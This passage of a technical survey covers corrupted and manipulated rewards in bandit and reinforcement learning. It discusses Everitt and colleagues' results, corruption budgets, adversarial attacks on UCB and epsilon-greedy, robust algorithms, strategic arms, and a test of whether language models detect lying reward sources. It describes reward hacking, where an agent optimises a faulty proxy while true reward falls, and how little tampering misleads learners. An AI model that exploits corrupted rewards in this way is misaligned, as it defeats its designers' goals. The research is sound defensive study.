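In this model, the corruption function depends only on the state and doesn't change over time. Everitt and colleagues list as open questions what happens when the corruption changes or the agent's actions influence it. Allowing either can't help the learner in the worst case, since it only enlarges the set of possible environments.

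### Bayesian agents that allow for corruption

An agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximise the expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues compare such an agent with one that maximises observed reward, under three assumptions that make the problem much easier. At most q of the risky states, meaning those outside a known safe set, are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there. High rewards are plentiful; for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

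Both agents can still average a regret of 1 − 1/n per round in the long run, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this is 0.99, out of a maximum possible reward of 1.

The proof needs only two corrupt states. Suppose the 100 states show rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. After exploring, the agent settles on the state it considers best, perhaps the one showing 1.00. There is an environment with identical observations where that state's true reward is 0.01, the state showing 0.01 has a true reward of 1.00, and all the other readings are correct. The agent behaves the same way there, so it earns 0.01 per round when it could have earned 1.00.

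An agent that avoids perfect scores and settles on the state showing 0.90 fails in the same way if that state is corrupt. The safe states don't help because they all have the lowest reward in this construction.

The theorem concerns regret in the worst environment in the class. By definition, the agent that allows for corruption maximises expected true reward under its own beliefs, which may give that environment little weight. If those beliefs are accurate, high worst-case regret may matter little. Everitt and colleagues show that quantilisation, which chooses at random among many high-scoring states, gives much lower worst-case regret under the same assumptions.

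They also ran the ordinary kind of agent on a small grid. One faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. After a million steps, its observed reward averaged about 0.92 per step, while its true reward averaged between 0.01 and 0.03.

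### What can break the tie

The learner needs information beyond the observed rewards to rule out one of the worlds. Designers might know that certain states are safe, meaning that the reward observed there is always correct. In the two-arm example, knowing that arm 2's measurement is safe would identify the true world, but knowing this about arm 1 would not help, because arm 1 is the same in both worlds.

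A limit on the number of corrupt states sometimes helps. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, one state shows 0, another shows 1, and at most one reading is wrong. This rules out only the case where both readings are wrong. In the other three cases, the state showing 1 is at least as good as the other, so choosing it is safe. But in the example with arms at 0.5 and 1, one wrong reading can reverse the ranking, so the same limit doesn't help.

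Designers could also assume a limit on the size of the errors. A corruption budget caps the total error across all rounds. In the false-signal world, Arm 2's signal is off by 1 in each of 5,000 rounds, so a budget below 5,000 would rule that world out. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every observed reward is close to the true one, but rejected this because all their examples violate it.

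A preference for simpler explanations does little to settle whether the world or the measure changed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the related problem of working out what people want from how they behave. A person who wants something and pursues it competently acts exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst means of getting it. The second description is longer only by the few instructions needed to reverse the first, so simplicity hardly separates them. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no preferences and every action is built in. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing assumptions are normative and can't come from observation alone. The two explanations in the two-arm example are similarly matched, since each involves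 one change at one date.

The remaining option is to give the agent a second source of evidence. In Everitt and colleagues' model, where at most q states give corrupted readings, an agent can learn the true rewards if it can also check each state's reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, because most of those readings must be correct.

### Do language models use the extra evidence?

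A tie-breaker is useful only if the learner interprets it correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with language models and a game with two options, where exactly one pays each round. A source reports the results. After round 4, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. If the payouts swap and the source stays honest, the reports are the same, character for character, as if the payouts had stayed put and the source had started lying.

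The models then saw one verified record, which showed one round's actual result next to the source's report. Under the rules, a source that starts lying lies in every later round, so one record is enough to tell whether it is honest. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

| Model | Caught a lying source | Wrongly accused an honest source, nothing changed | Wrongly accused an honest source, payouts swapped |
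|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 94% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | almost 100% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |

Some of the errors in the last column are probably misreadings of the prompt. When told outright that the payouts had swapped and the source was honest, the 72B model still answered wrongly 11% of the time. It made no such mistakes when nothing had changed, so the 38% is the more reliable figure. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. The Qwen models cleared an honest source much more often if the record checked round 5 instead of round 6.

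The correct diagnosis often did not affect the models' choices. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options would give a reward, when a lying source had recommended the wrong one. On histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as a liar, they still chose its recommended option more than 80% of the time.

The models date from 2024, and Nik Khah notes that they might recognize honest sources more often if they could reason before answering. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well current systems would do. But it shows that an agent can have decisive evidence about its reward channel and still treat a real change as a false signal.

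### How much this matters for ordinary proxies

Everitt and colleagues call their No Free Lunch theorem "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. But designers choose a proxy because they believe it is connected to the true reward. They may know, for instance, that readers' tastes change over months, so an overnight jump in click rate on the day of a redesign is probably a measurement effect.

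Partial knowledge of this kind lowers the expected loss. If the designers in the two-arm example believe that the jump is real with probability p, their expected loss is (1 − p)T/4 if they follow it and pT/4 if they ignore it. With p = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, following it loses 250 on average, well below the worst-case figure of 1,250. The loss still grows in proportion to T, however, because further play never changes p. If following a false jump loses five times as much as ignoring a real one, the designers should follow the jump only if p is above 5/6.

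The probability that a jump is genuine must apply to the arms the learner moves to, which may differ greatly from the average arm. Suppose 1,000 headlines have click rates between 0.4 and 0.6. Ten of them truly improve by 0.1, and a fault raises the measured click rate of another by 0.4. Ten of the eleven jumps are genuine, but the faulty headline now has the highest measured click rate, so a learner that tracks click rates will show that one.

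A strong correlation between proxy and true reward gives limited protection for the same reason. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy encounters. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

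The earlier site with 1,001 headlines fits this definition. If the reference policy picks headlines at random, click rates and satisfaction rates have a correlation of about 0.9, yet optimising the click rate still leads to the faulty headline. In the two-arm example, the proxy matches the true reward perfectly for the first 5,000 rounds, so the designers couldn't have foreseen the jump by comparing the two over those rounds.

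## How much outside tampering with rewards can a learner withstand?

A learner that sees only the proxy reward can't distinguish a real improvement from a false signal if the signal may be wrong by any amount in any round. A corruption budget C limits the total error over all rounds, which is enough for some guarantees on the true reward. This assumption suits cases where outsiders tamper with only a few observations. For example, a competitor's bots might repeatedly load an advertisement without clicking on it to make it look unpopular.

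Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the model with this kind of click fraud in mind. Each arm has a fixed distribution of true rewards. In every round, an adversary may alter the rewards before the learner observes one of them, as long as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\right| \le C$$

where $r_t(a)$ is arm a's true reward in round t and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the altered one. Turning a click into a non-click uses one unit of the budget.

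This adversary knows the probability that the learner will play each arm, but not which arm the learner will draw, so it can waste budget on arms that the learner doesn't play. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the adversary acts after seeing the chosen arm and its reward, and only the change to that reward counts towards C. The same C then restricts the adversary much less, because it wastes none of its budget on unplayed arms.

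### A few altered rewards can be enough

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves that an adversary who sees each choice before altering its reward can make epsilon-greedy or UCB play a bad arm almost always, with total tampering of order log T over T rounds. The adversary doesn't need to know the arms' means. In one simulation, two arms had normally distributed rewards with means of 0.1 and 0, and epsilon-greedy explored with probability 1/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds, it played the worse arm 6 times without tampering and 9,994 times with it. In a similar simulation over ten million rounds, UCB played the worse arm 156 times without tampering and in all but two rounds with it.

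A small amount of tampering can mislead these learners because they soon cut back on any arm that looks bad. Early averages come from only a few rewards, so a small total change to those rewards can reverse the ranking. The learner then rarely plays the good arm, so it gathers little evidence to correct the mistake, and the adversary has few rewards left to falsify. To keep regret low when rewards are fixed, a learner has to play seemingly bad arms rarely, but this also makes it slow to notice when rewards really change.

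The more a learner explores, the more tampering it takes to mislead it. With two arms and an exploration rate of 1/t, the learner explores the good arm only about five times in 10,000 rounds. With a constant rate of 0.1, it does so about 500 times, and the total tampering in Jun and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. However, constant exploration causes linear regret even when nobody tampers.

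Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, finds that the least tampering an adversary needs to succeed over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ against UCB, up to a very slowly growing factor, and of order $\log T$ against epsilon-greedy with declining exploration.

In both papers, the adversary can change a reward by any amount, whereas a click can change by at most 1. Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. But Lykouris and colleagues point out that even when rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering with the first few rounds (on the order of log T) can cause an algorithm that permanently drops poor arms to discard the best one, which makes its regret linear.

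### Allowing for a known budget

If the designers know C, they can make the learner more cautious. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, which plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average falls below another's by more than the sum of their two error margins. Total tampering of C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so they widen each margin to

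$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n(a)}} + \frac{C}{n(a)}$$

where n(a) is the number of times the learner has played arm a and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Suppose C is 100, the true gap between two arms is 0.1, and sampling noise is negligible. After n plays of each arm, tampering can shrink the observed gap by at most 100/n, and the two margins require another 200/n. The learner therefore drops the worse arm after at most 3,000 plays, losing at most 300 in total reward. If the gap were 0.2, it would need half as many plays and lose twice as much on each, so the maximum loss would still be 300.

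Even when nobody tampers, the learner still needs 2,000 plays to satisfy the wider margins and loses 200 in reward. Designers also rarely know C, and the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low.

### Learners that sample at different rates

Lykouris and colleagues remove the need to know C by running about log T copies of the elimination algorithm, which they call layers.

1. In each round the learner picks layer ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and gives any remaining probability to layer 1.
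2. That layer chooses the arm and records the reward in its own averages.
3. When a layer drops an arm, all the layers that act more often drop it too.

The adversary must act before it knows which layer will be used. If C is 100, layer 7 is used in one round out of 128, so on average it is exposed to less than one unit of tampering, and slightly wider margins are enough to protect it. The faster layers lack this protection and may drop the best arm, but layer 7 eventually overrules them by dropping the worse one. If this leaves a faster layer with no arms, the learner uses an arm that a slower layer has kept.

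With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

where $\Delta(a)$ is arm a's gap. The expensive part is waiting for the slow layer. Suppose layer 7 needs 1,000 plays of each of two arms. Those 2,000 turns take about 256,000 rounds, and in the meantime the faster layers may play the worse arm almost every time. This is why the bound multiplies C by both the number of arms and 1/Δ.

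The paper also gives a version that counts tampering separately for each arm. The term for arm a then depends only on the tampering with that arm or with the best arm, whichever is larger. This version suits settings where the arms themselves do the tampering.

### Giving bad arms another chance

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) avoids the multiplication with an algorithm that never drops an arm. The algorithm, BARBAR (for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last.

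1. At the end of an epoch, the learner estimates each arm's gap from that epoch's rewards alone.
2. In the next epoch it plays each arm a number of times proportional to one over the square of its estimated gap, up to a limit that rises with each epoch.
3. It chooses the arm at random in every round, with probabilities that produce these numbers on average.

An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 thus gets a twenty-fifth as many plays as one with an estimated gap of 0.1, but never zero. Tampering in one epoch distorts mainly the plays in the next, and fresh data then replace the false estimates. To keep the learner confused, an adversary would have to tamper with ever longer epochs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true regret is of order

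$$KC + \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K}{\delta}\log T\right)$$

C is now added to the ordinary regret, not multiplied by 1/Δ. The factor of K remains because an adversary can make all the arms look equally good for one epoch, which leads the learner to give every arm a full share of the next, longer epoch. Gupta and colleagues construct an example where this happens, so a better analysis of the same algorithm couldn't remove the factor.

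BARBAR's constants make it impractical at short horizons. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, its first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds, so it would choose between the arms at random for all 10,000.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use no layers, epochs or tests. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. After each play, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm and adds the result to the arm's total. The division makes up for the rounds in which the arm went unplayed, so the estimate is right on average. The probability of playing arm i in round t is

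$$w_{t,i} = \frac{4}{\left(\eta_t(\hat L_{t-1,i} - x)\right)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t}$$

where $\hat L_{t-1,i}$ is the arm's estimated total loss so far and x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If an arm is worse by Δ per round, its total loss is about Δt higher after t rounds, and the formula gives it a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ of being played. With Δ = 0.1, that probability is 1% at round 10,000 and 0.01% at round one million. Summed over T rounds, these probabilities give about $\log T/\Delta^2$ expected plays of the arm, the same order as UCB, although the algorithm never estimates a gap.

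If one arm is strictly best before any tampering, expected regret is of order

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \sqrt{C\sum_{i \ne i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}}$$

The algorithm needs neither C nor T as an input. Even if an adversary chooses every reward, expected static regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) sharpens the bound for large C by replacing log T with roughly log(T/C).

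These results don't contradict Jun and colleagues, because the three papers count C differently. They assume that the adversary acts before the learner draws an arm, and they count changes to arms that the learner doesn't play. To hide a gap of 0.1 throughout 10,000 rounds, such an adversary would have to alter the good arm's reward in every round, bringing C to about 1,000. An adversary who sees the learner's choice first only has to alter the reward in the few rounds when the learner tries that arm.

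### Regret on true and on altered rewards

Zimmert and Seldin's bound applies to regret on the altered rewards, so its $\sqrt C$ term is not directly comparable to the larger KC term in Gupta and colleagues' bound. Tampering can change the learner's total reward by up to C and the best arm's total by up to C in the other direction, so regret on the true rewards can differ from regret on the altered rewards by as much as 2C.

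As an example, consider a problem with two arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and a C of 1,000. With a refined estimate of the losses, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about 2,000, including its constants. Converting this to a guarantee for true regret adds about another 2,000, for a total of about 4,000. That is far below the 100,000 a learner would lose by always playing the worse arm.

A publisher gains nothing from clicks by bots, so true regret is the relevant measure for click fraud. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for both click fraud and fake reviews.

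No algorithm can keep true regret below order C on every problem, where C is the adversary's budget. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, two arms have a gap of 1, but an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 on average. Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C. The impossibility result for real and false signals therefore still applies, but only during the rounds that the budget can cover. The lower bound is higher when rewards are rare, as with rarely clicked advertisements. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. An adversary who only has to replace the 1s uses p of the budget per round on average, so the budget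 lasts about C/p rounds, and the paper's lower bound is proportional to C/p when p is small.

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound: any algorithm with regret of order log T without tampering has, with constant probability, regret of order C on some tampered problem. Tsallis-INF avoids this lower bound only because its own guarantee is for an expected value, where runs in which the learner beats the benchmark can offset runs with large losses.

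### When the error never stops

All these bounds are useful only if C grows more slowly than T. If the proxy is off by b in a share p of the rounds, then

$$C = p\,b\,T$$

and the guarantee on true regret is linear. In the earlier headline example, the teasing headline's click rate overstates satisfaction by 0.20 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds C is 2,000, and KC is 4,000. Always showing the wrong headline loses only 0.08 × 10,000 = 800 satisfied readers, so the guarantee is empty. If the error occurred in only a tenth of the rounds, C would be 200 over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. The average loss that the guarantee allows would never fall.

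However, a large C doesn't always mean a large loss, because the budget includes errors whether or not they reverse the ranking. An error of 0.20 in a random tenth of the rounds raises the teaser's average click rate by only 0.02. If the proxy is otherwise accurate, it still ranks the headlines correctly, because 0.02 is less than the true gap of 0.08.

Zimmert and Seldin describe an alternative condition by Seldin and Slivkins (2014) that allows total tampering to grow linearly with the number of rounds. By round t, the adversary may have altered at most tΔ/4 observations of an arm with gap Δ. For the best arm, the limit is t/4 times the smallest gap. Tampering can then at most halve the gaps on average, and an algorithm called EXP3++ still keeps its regret nearly logarithmic. With a gap of 0.1, the limit is 25,000 altered observations per arm in a million rounds, but only two in the first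 100. Gupta and colleagues object that the condition therefore rules out almost all early tampering.

### Linear and contextual bandits

When a learner predicts rewards from d features, one false reward can change its predictions for many arms. Jiafan He and colleagues protect the regression by giving full weight to observations from familiar kinds of arms and less weight to those from arms whose unusual features make the learner very uncertain. A false reward from one of these unusual arms could otherwise move the estimates a long way.

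If the total amount of tampering, C, is known, regret over T rounds with d features is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bounds. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gave an earlier bound in which C multiplies $d\sqrt T$. With 10 features, a million rounds and a C of 1,000, the two terms of the newer bound add up to 20,000, while the older bound comes to about ten million. In the 2021 paper's simulations, averaged over ten runs, a version of its algorithm for unknown C did worse than standard methods when there was no tampering and much better once C reached 180.

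If C is unknown, He and colleagues get regret of order $d\sqrt T$ as long as C is at most $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 over a million rounds. For larger C, they prove that any algorithm with near-optimal regret without tampering has linear regret on some problem. Their adversary acts after the learner chooses, so the reason is the same as in Jun and colleagues' result. A learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ plays an arm that looks clearly worse at most about $\sqrt T$ times, and a budget of that size can falsify the rewards from all of those plays.

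He and colleagues also report two bounds by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022). One has a term of order $d^4C$ for an adversary who acts before the choice, but the method is too slow to compute in practice. The other replaces C with

$$C_r = \sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^2}$$

where $c_t$ is the size of the alteration in round t. If 1,000 units are spread evenly over a million rounds, $C_r$ is also 1,000. If the adversary spends them on 1,000 rounds with an alteration of 1 each, it is about 31,600. This bound is therefore better suited to small constant errors than to occasional large ones.

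If every round has an error of size e, then C equals eT, and He and colleagues' bound becomes $d\sqrt T + deT$. For algorithms designed for a misspecified linear model, the second term is $\sqrt d\,eT$. With 100 features (d = 100), He and colleagues' second term is ten times as large because their algorithm also allows for arbitrary tampering.

### Drift and tampering together

The corruption model assumes that true rewards come from fixed distributions, so real drift counts as tampering. If two headlines swap click rates of 0.6 and 0.5 halfway through 10,000 rounds, the swap adds 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 to the total corruption C, and the benchmark remains the headline that was better at the start.

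Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee allows one kind of drift alongside tampering. The arms' true means may rise and fall, even in response to the learner's past choices, as long as the gaps between them stay fixed. For example, seasonal changes in traffic that affect all headlines equally do not weaken the guarantee. Any change in the gaps counts towards C.

This also covers learning from comparisons, where a person sees two options and picks the better one. Zimmert and Seldin use one copy of Tsallis-INF to choose each of the two options. When one copy switches to a stronger option, the other copy's options all win less often by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Without tampering, regret is logarithmic if one option is strictly best. Their bound for altered rewards appears to extend to raters who sometimes report the wrong winner, where C limits the number of false reports.

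To follow changes in the gaps as well, a learner needs limits on both drift and tampering. A change of size s that lasts for L rounds uses s of the variation budget V if it is real, and sL of the corruption budget C if it is false, so the learner can use a change's duration to tell which it is. In the example where arm 1 always gives 0.5 and arm 2's signal jumps from 0 to 1, suppose the designers know that V is at most 1 and C at most 100. Once the learner notices the jump, it can play arm 2 for 101 rounds. If the jump is false, the signal must fall back within that time, and the learner loses about 50. If the signal stays at 1, the improvement is real, and arm 2 can't get worse because the rise has used up V.

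Small changes take much longer to confirm. With the same C, an adversary could fake an improvement of 0.02 for 5,000 rounds. In the hardest drift problem for a million rounds and a V of 10, the best arm leads by only 0.02 and changes about every 2,150 rounds. Each real change therefore ends before it has lasted long enough for the learner to rule out tampering.

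## What happens when the options being chosen inflate their own rewards?

A corruption budget limits how much outsiders can distort the rewards. But the people with the most reason to distort a reward are often those behind the arms, such as headline writers, marketplace sellers or restaurants on a review site. The literature calls them strategic arms. They usually want the algorithm to choose them, which makes them more predictable than a saboteur. How much true reward the learner loses depends mainly on what the arms give up by inflating their rewards and on what else the learner can observe.

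### Arms with a limited budget

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study arms that want as many plays as possible. Whenever the learner plays arm i, the arm may alter its own reward, as long as its alterations total at most $B_i$ over the horizon. For example, a restaurant might offer discounts to get better ratings, but it can afford only so many. The learner observes the altered reward, while regret counts the true one. UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with suitably declining exploration all have true regret of order

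$$\max(B,\ K\ln T)$$

where B is the sum of the arms' budgets and the gaps count as constants. None of the three algorithms needs to know B.

For UCB, the proof compares how quickly the inflation and the bonus shrink. If an arm has a budget of $B_i$, its average after n plays is too high by at most $B_i/n$. Let Δ be the arm's true gap. After $3B_i/\Delta$ plays, the inflation is at most Δ/3. After $81\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays, UCB's bonus is also at most Δ/3. (Here σ measures the noise, and is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1.) Once the arm has passed both numbers, the learner plays it again only if lucky draws make up the last third of the gap, which is rare. Each play loses Δ, so the arm adds at most about

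$$\max\left(3B_i,\ \frac{81\sigma^2\ln T}{\Delta}\right)$$

to the regret.

The gap cancels in the first term. Suppose one headline satisfies 60% of visitors and another satisfies 50%, and the second one's writer can fake 50 units of reward. If we ignore noise and bonuses, the worse headline's average stays above 0.6 for 500 plays, and the site loses 0.1 on each, or 50 in total. If the worse headline satisfied only 40%, it would stay ahead for 250 plays and the site would lose 0.2 on each, which is again 50 in total.

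### Inflating a bad arm and sabotaging a good one

Jun and colleagues' adversary, by contrast, can make UCB and epsilon-greedy fail with tampering of order log T. The results differ because Feng and colleagues' model doesn't let anyone lower the reward of the truly best arm. The other arms may use any strategy, and the bound holds even if a single adversary controls all of them. Raising the best arm's reward is also allowed, since it only leads to more plays of that arm.

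The learner plays an inflated arm more often, and each extra play adds a true reward that dilutes the false ones. Lowering the best arm's reward makes the learner play it less, so it collects fewer of the true rewards that would correct the false average. The table shows the effect on UCB1 over 10,000 rounds, with true rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and no noise.

| Use of a budget of about 50 | Plays of the worse headline | Satisfied visitors lost |
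|---|---|---|
| None | about 880 | about 88 |
| Inflate the worse headline | about 1,460 | about 146 |
| Make the better headline's rate look like 0.1 | about 9,900 | about 990 |

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover sellers who post bad reviews of a competitor.

When the restriction holds, ordinary algorithms have a better guarantee than some algorithms built to resist corruption. Feng and colleagues note that Gupta, Koren and Talwar's bound, which allows tampering with any arm, multiplies the tampering budget by the number of arms.

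### What self-interested arms would do

The upper bound allows for any behaviour, and under UCB, arms pursuing their own interests do no less harm. Feng and colleagues prove that every arm has a dominant strategy, one that is best for it whatever the others do, which is to spend its whole budget the first time the learner plays it. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the arm should raise each reward to 1 until its budget runs out.

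The proof compares spending early with waiting, play by play, and shows that waiting never gains an arm more plays on average. This isn't obvious, because the plays that early spending attracts shrink the arm's bonus and dilute the inflation while the other arms' bonuses are still large. An arm that waited would face weaker competition.

When all the arms follow this strategy, regret is at least

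$$\Delta_{\min}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{B_i}{2\Delta_i} - O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With two arms, the first term is half the budget, so the upper bound's linear dependence on B is unavoidable.

The same lower bound holds for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling if the arms spend everything at once. But Feng and colleagues could not determine whether that is the arms' best strategy, because these algorithms choose partly at random. They left open what the equilibrium is for either algorithm, and whether regret at equilibrium is lower.

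The simulations used three arms with normally distributed rewards, with means of 5, 8 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in proportion to the budget of the two worse arms, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference, because the extra reward was spread over its many plays.

### Choosing several arms at once

A crowdsourcing platform may hire several workers for each task, and each has a reason to make their work look better than it is. Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, extend the model to learners that choose a set of arms in each round and observe the altered reward of every arm in the set. Their version of UCB adds a second bonus to each arm's index:

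$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{3\log t}{2n_t(a)}} + \frac{B_{\max}}{n_t(a)}$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest budget of any arm, and the learner must know it. The extra bonus raises honest arms' scores by as much as a manipulator could have inflated its own.

With m arms, regret is of order $m\log T + mB_{\max}$. The second term counts the largest budget once for every arm, even if only one arm has a nonzero budget, whereas Feng and colleagues' bound adds up the actual budgets. Dong and colleagues say that the learner in Feng and colleagues' model has to know how much of its budget each arm has used so far, but that learner sees only the altered rewards. Dong and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than $B_{\max}$.

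### Arms that keep part of the reward

Arms may lower their rewards if they try to maximize the money they keep rather than how often they are chosen. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), the chosen arm receives a private reward and decides how much to pass on to the learner. For example, the learner could be a firm that hires one of several contractors each month. The learner's observations are accurate because it receives the amounts it observes, but the best arm can withhold reward.

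Suppose one arm receives 1 whenever it is played, the other receives 0.8, and the learner runs Exp3. If the arms compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, gets nearly all the plays and keeps about 0.2 per round. If both pass on nothing, the learner earns nothing and plays them about equally often, so they keep averages of about 0.5 and 0.4 per round, which is more than either keeps by competing.

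The learner's regret is nevertheless almost zero, because neither arm offered a better reward. Playing one arm throughout wouldn't help, because that arm would have no incentive to give the learner any reward.

Such collusion needs a way to deter cheating. If the arms can see how much reward the others pass on, each threatens to pass on all of its own as soon as another passes on any. If they can see only which arm the learner plays, an arm that has fallen behind offers a tiny amount to catch up, and starts offering its full reward if it falls too far behind. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against every algorithm with low regret under adversarial rewards. With two arms and an algorithm whose regret is about $\sqrt T$, the learner can receive as little as about $T^{3/4}$ in total. With K arms, the proof requires the gap between the two highest mean rewards to be at most 1/K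 of the highest.

The arms' behaviour here is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no arm can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by acting differently. The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but Braverman and colleagues leave open whether better ones do too. The theorem doesn't cover UCB1, which has no low-regret guarantee under adversarial rewards.

They also give a mechanism, modelled on a second-price auction, that earns the learner almost the second-highest mean in every round, or about 0.8 in the example.

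1. The learner plays each arm once and treats the amount it passes on as a report of its mean.
2. It tells the arm with the highest report what the second-highest report was, and plays that arm for most of the remaining rounds. If the arm ever passes on a different amount, the learner stops playing it.
3. At the end, the learner plays each arm a few more times and lets it keep everything. An arm that reported w gets a number of these plays that rises with log w.

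The last step gives each arm a reason to report its mean honestly. An arm with mean μ that reports w gives up w in its first play and later gains about μ log w, and the difference μ log w − w is largest when w = μ. Each arm therefore has a dominant strategy. No mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest mean in the worst case. This mechanism works only if the arms know their own means and those means don't change. Braverman and colleagues suspect that the arms could collude again if the learner kept learning throughout.

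### Ratings from paid customers

A platform can also inflate rewards itself when it pays people to explore. Customers on a marketplace tend to buy whatever has the best average rating, so the platform learns about other products only by persuading someone to try them. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models a platform that runs a bandit algorithm and pays customers to follow its recommendations. The payment is the difference between the best average rating and the recommended product's.

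Customers who receive discounts tend to give higher ratings. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a payment of x adds an unknown amount f(x) to the rating, where f never decreases and satisfies

$$f(0) = 0, \qquad |f(x) - f(y)| \le l\,|x - y|$$

for some constant l. The platform observes only the sum of the true reward and the bias. It follows from the two conditions that an unpaid rating has no bias and that a payment of x adds at most lx.

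Under UCB, the platform pays for a product only when its average rating is lower than the leader's but its index is higher. The averages then differ by at most the product's own bonus, so the payment is also at most that bonus. As ratings accumulate, the bonus shrinks, and so do the payment and the bias it causes. Liu and colleagues add up the bias over all past ratings and show that a product's average is too high by at most 2l times its bonus, so the bias disappears as fast as the uncertainty does.

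In the regret bound, each worse product adds at most about

$$\frac{8(l+1)^2\log T}{\Delta}$$

compared with 8 log T/Δ when ratings are unbiased. For two products, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and l = 0.5, the limit on regret rises from about 1,105 to about 2,490. The limit on total payments is about 6,670, in the same units as the rewards.

With epsilon-greedy, the platform pays only when it explores. If the exploration rate falls like 1/t, each product gets on the order of log T exploratory plays, so the total bias is also of order log T. Regret and payments are of order log T too, given the usual lower bound on the gap. Liu and colleagues report the same rates for Thompson sampling. The payments in effect give each product a manipulation budget of order log T, and Feng and colleagues' theorem shows that inflation on this scale does little harm.

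The result depends on small payments causing only small biases. Suppose instead that any payment, however small, raised ratings by 0.2, and that two products had true means of 0.6 and 0.5. Whenever the worse product's average fell below the better one's, the next customer to try the worse product would receive a payment and give it a rating of 0.7 on average. The worse product could then keep its average near 0.6 indefinitely.

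### Paid ratings when the true rewards change

*Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) keeps this model of payments but lets the true rewards change. For abrupt changes, the platform uses discounted or sliding-window UCB. For continuous changes within a variation budget, it restarts an ordinary algorithm after each batch of rounds. The table omits logarithmic factors and shows how regret and payments grow when the number of breakpoints or the variation budget stays fixed.

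| Type of change | Algorithm | Regret | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints | Discounted UCB | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Breakpoints | Sliding-window UCB | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/4}$ |
| Continuous | UCB1 in batches | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Continuous | Epsilon-greedy in batches | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
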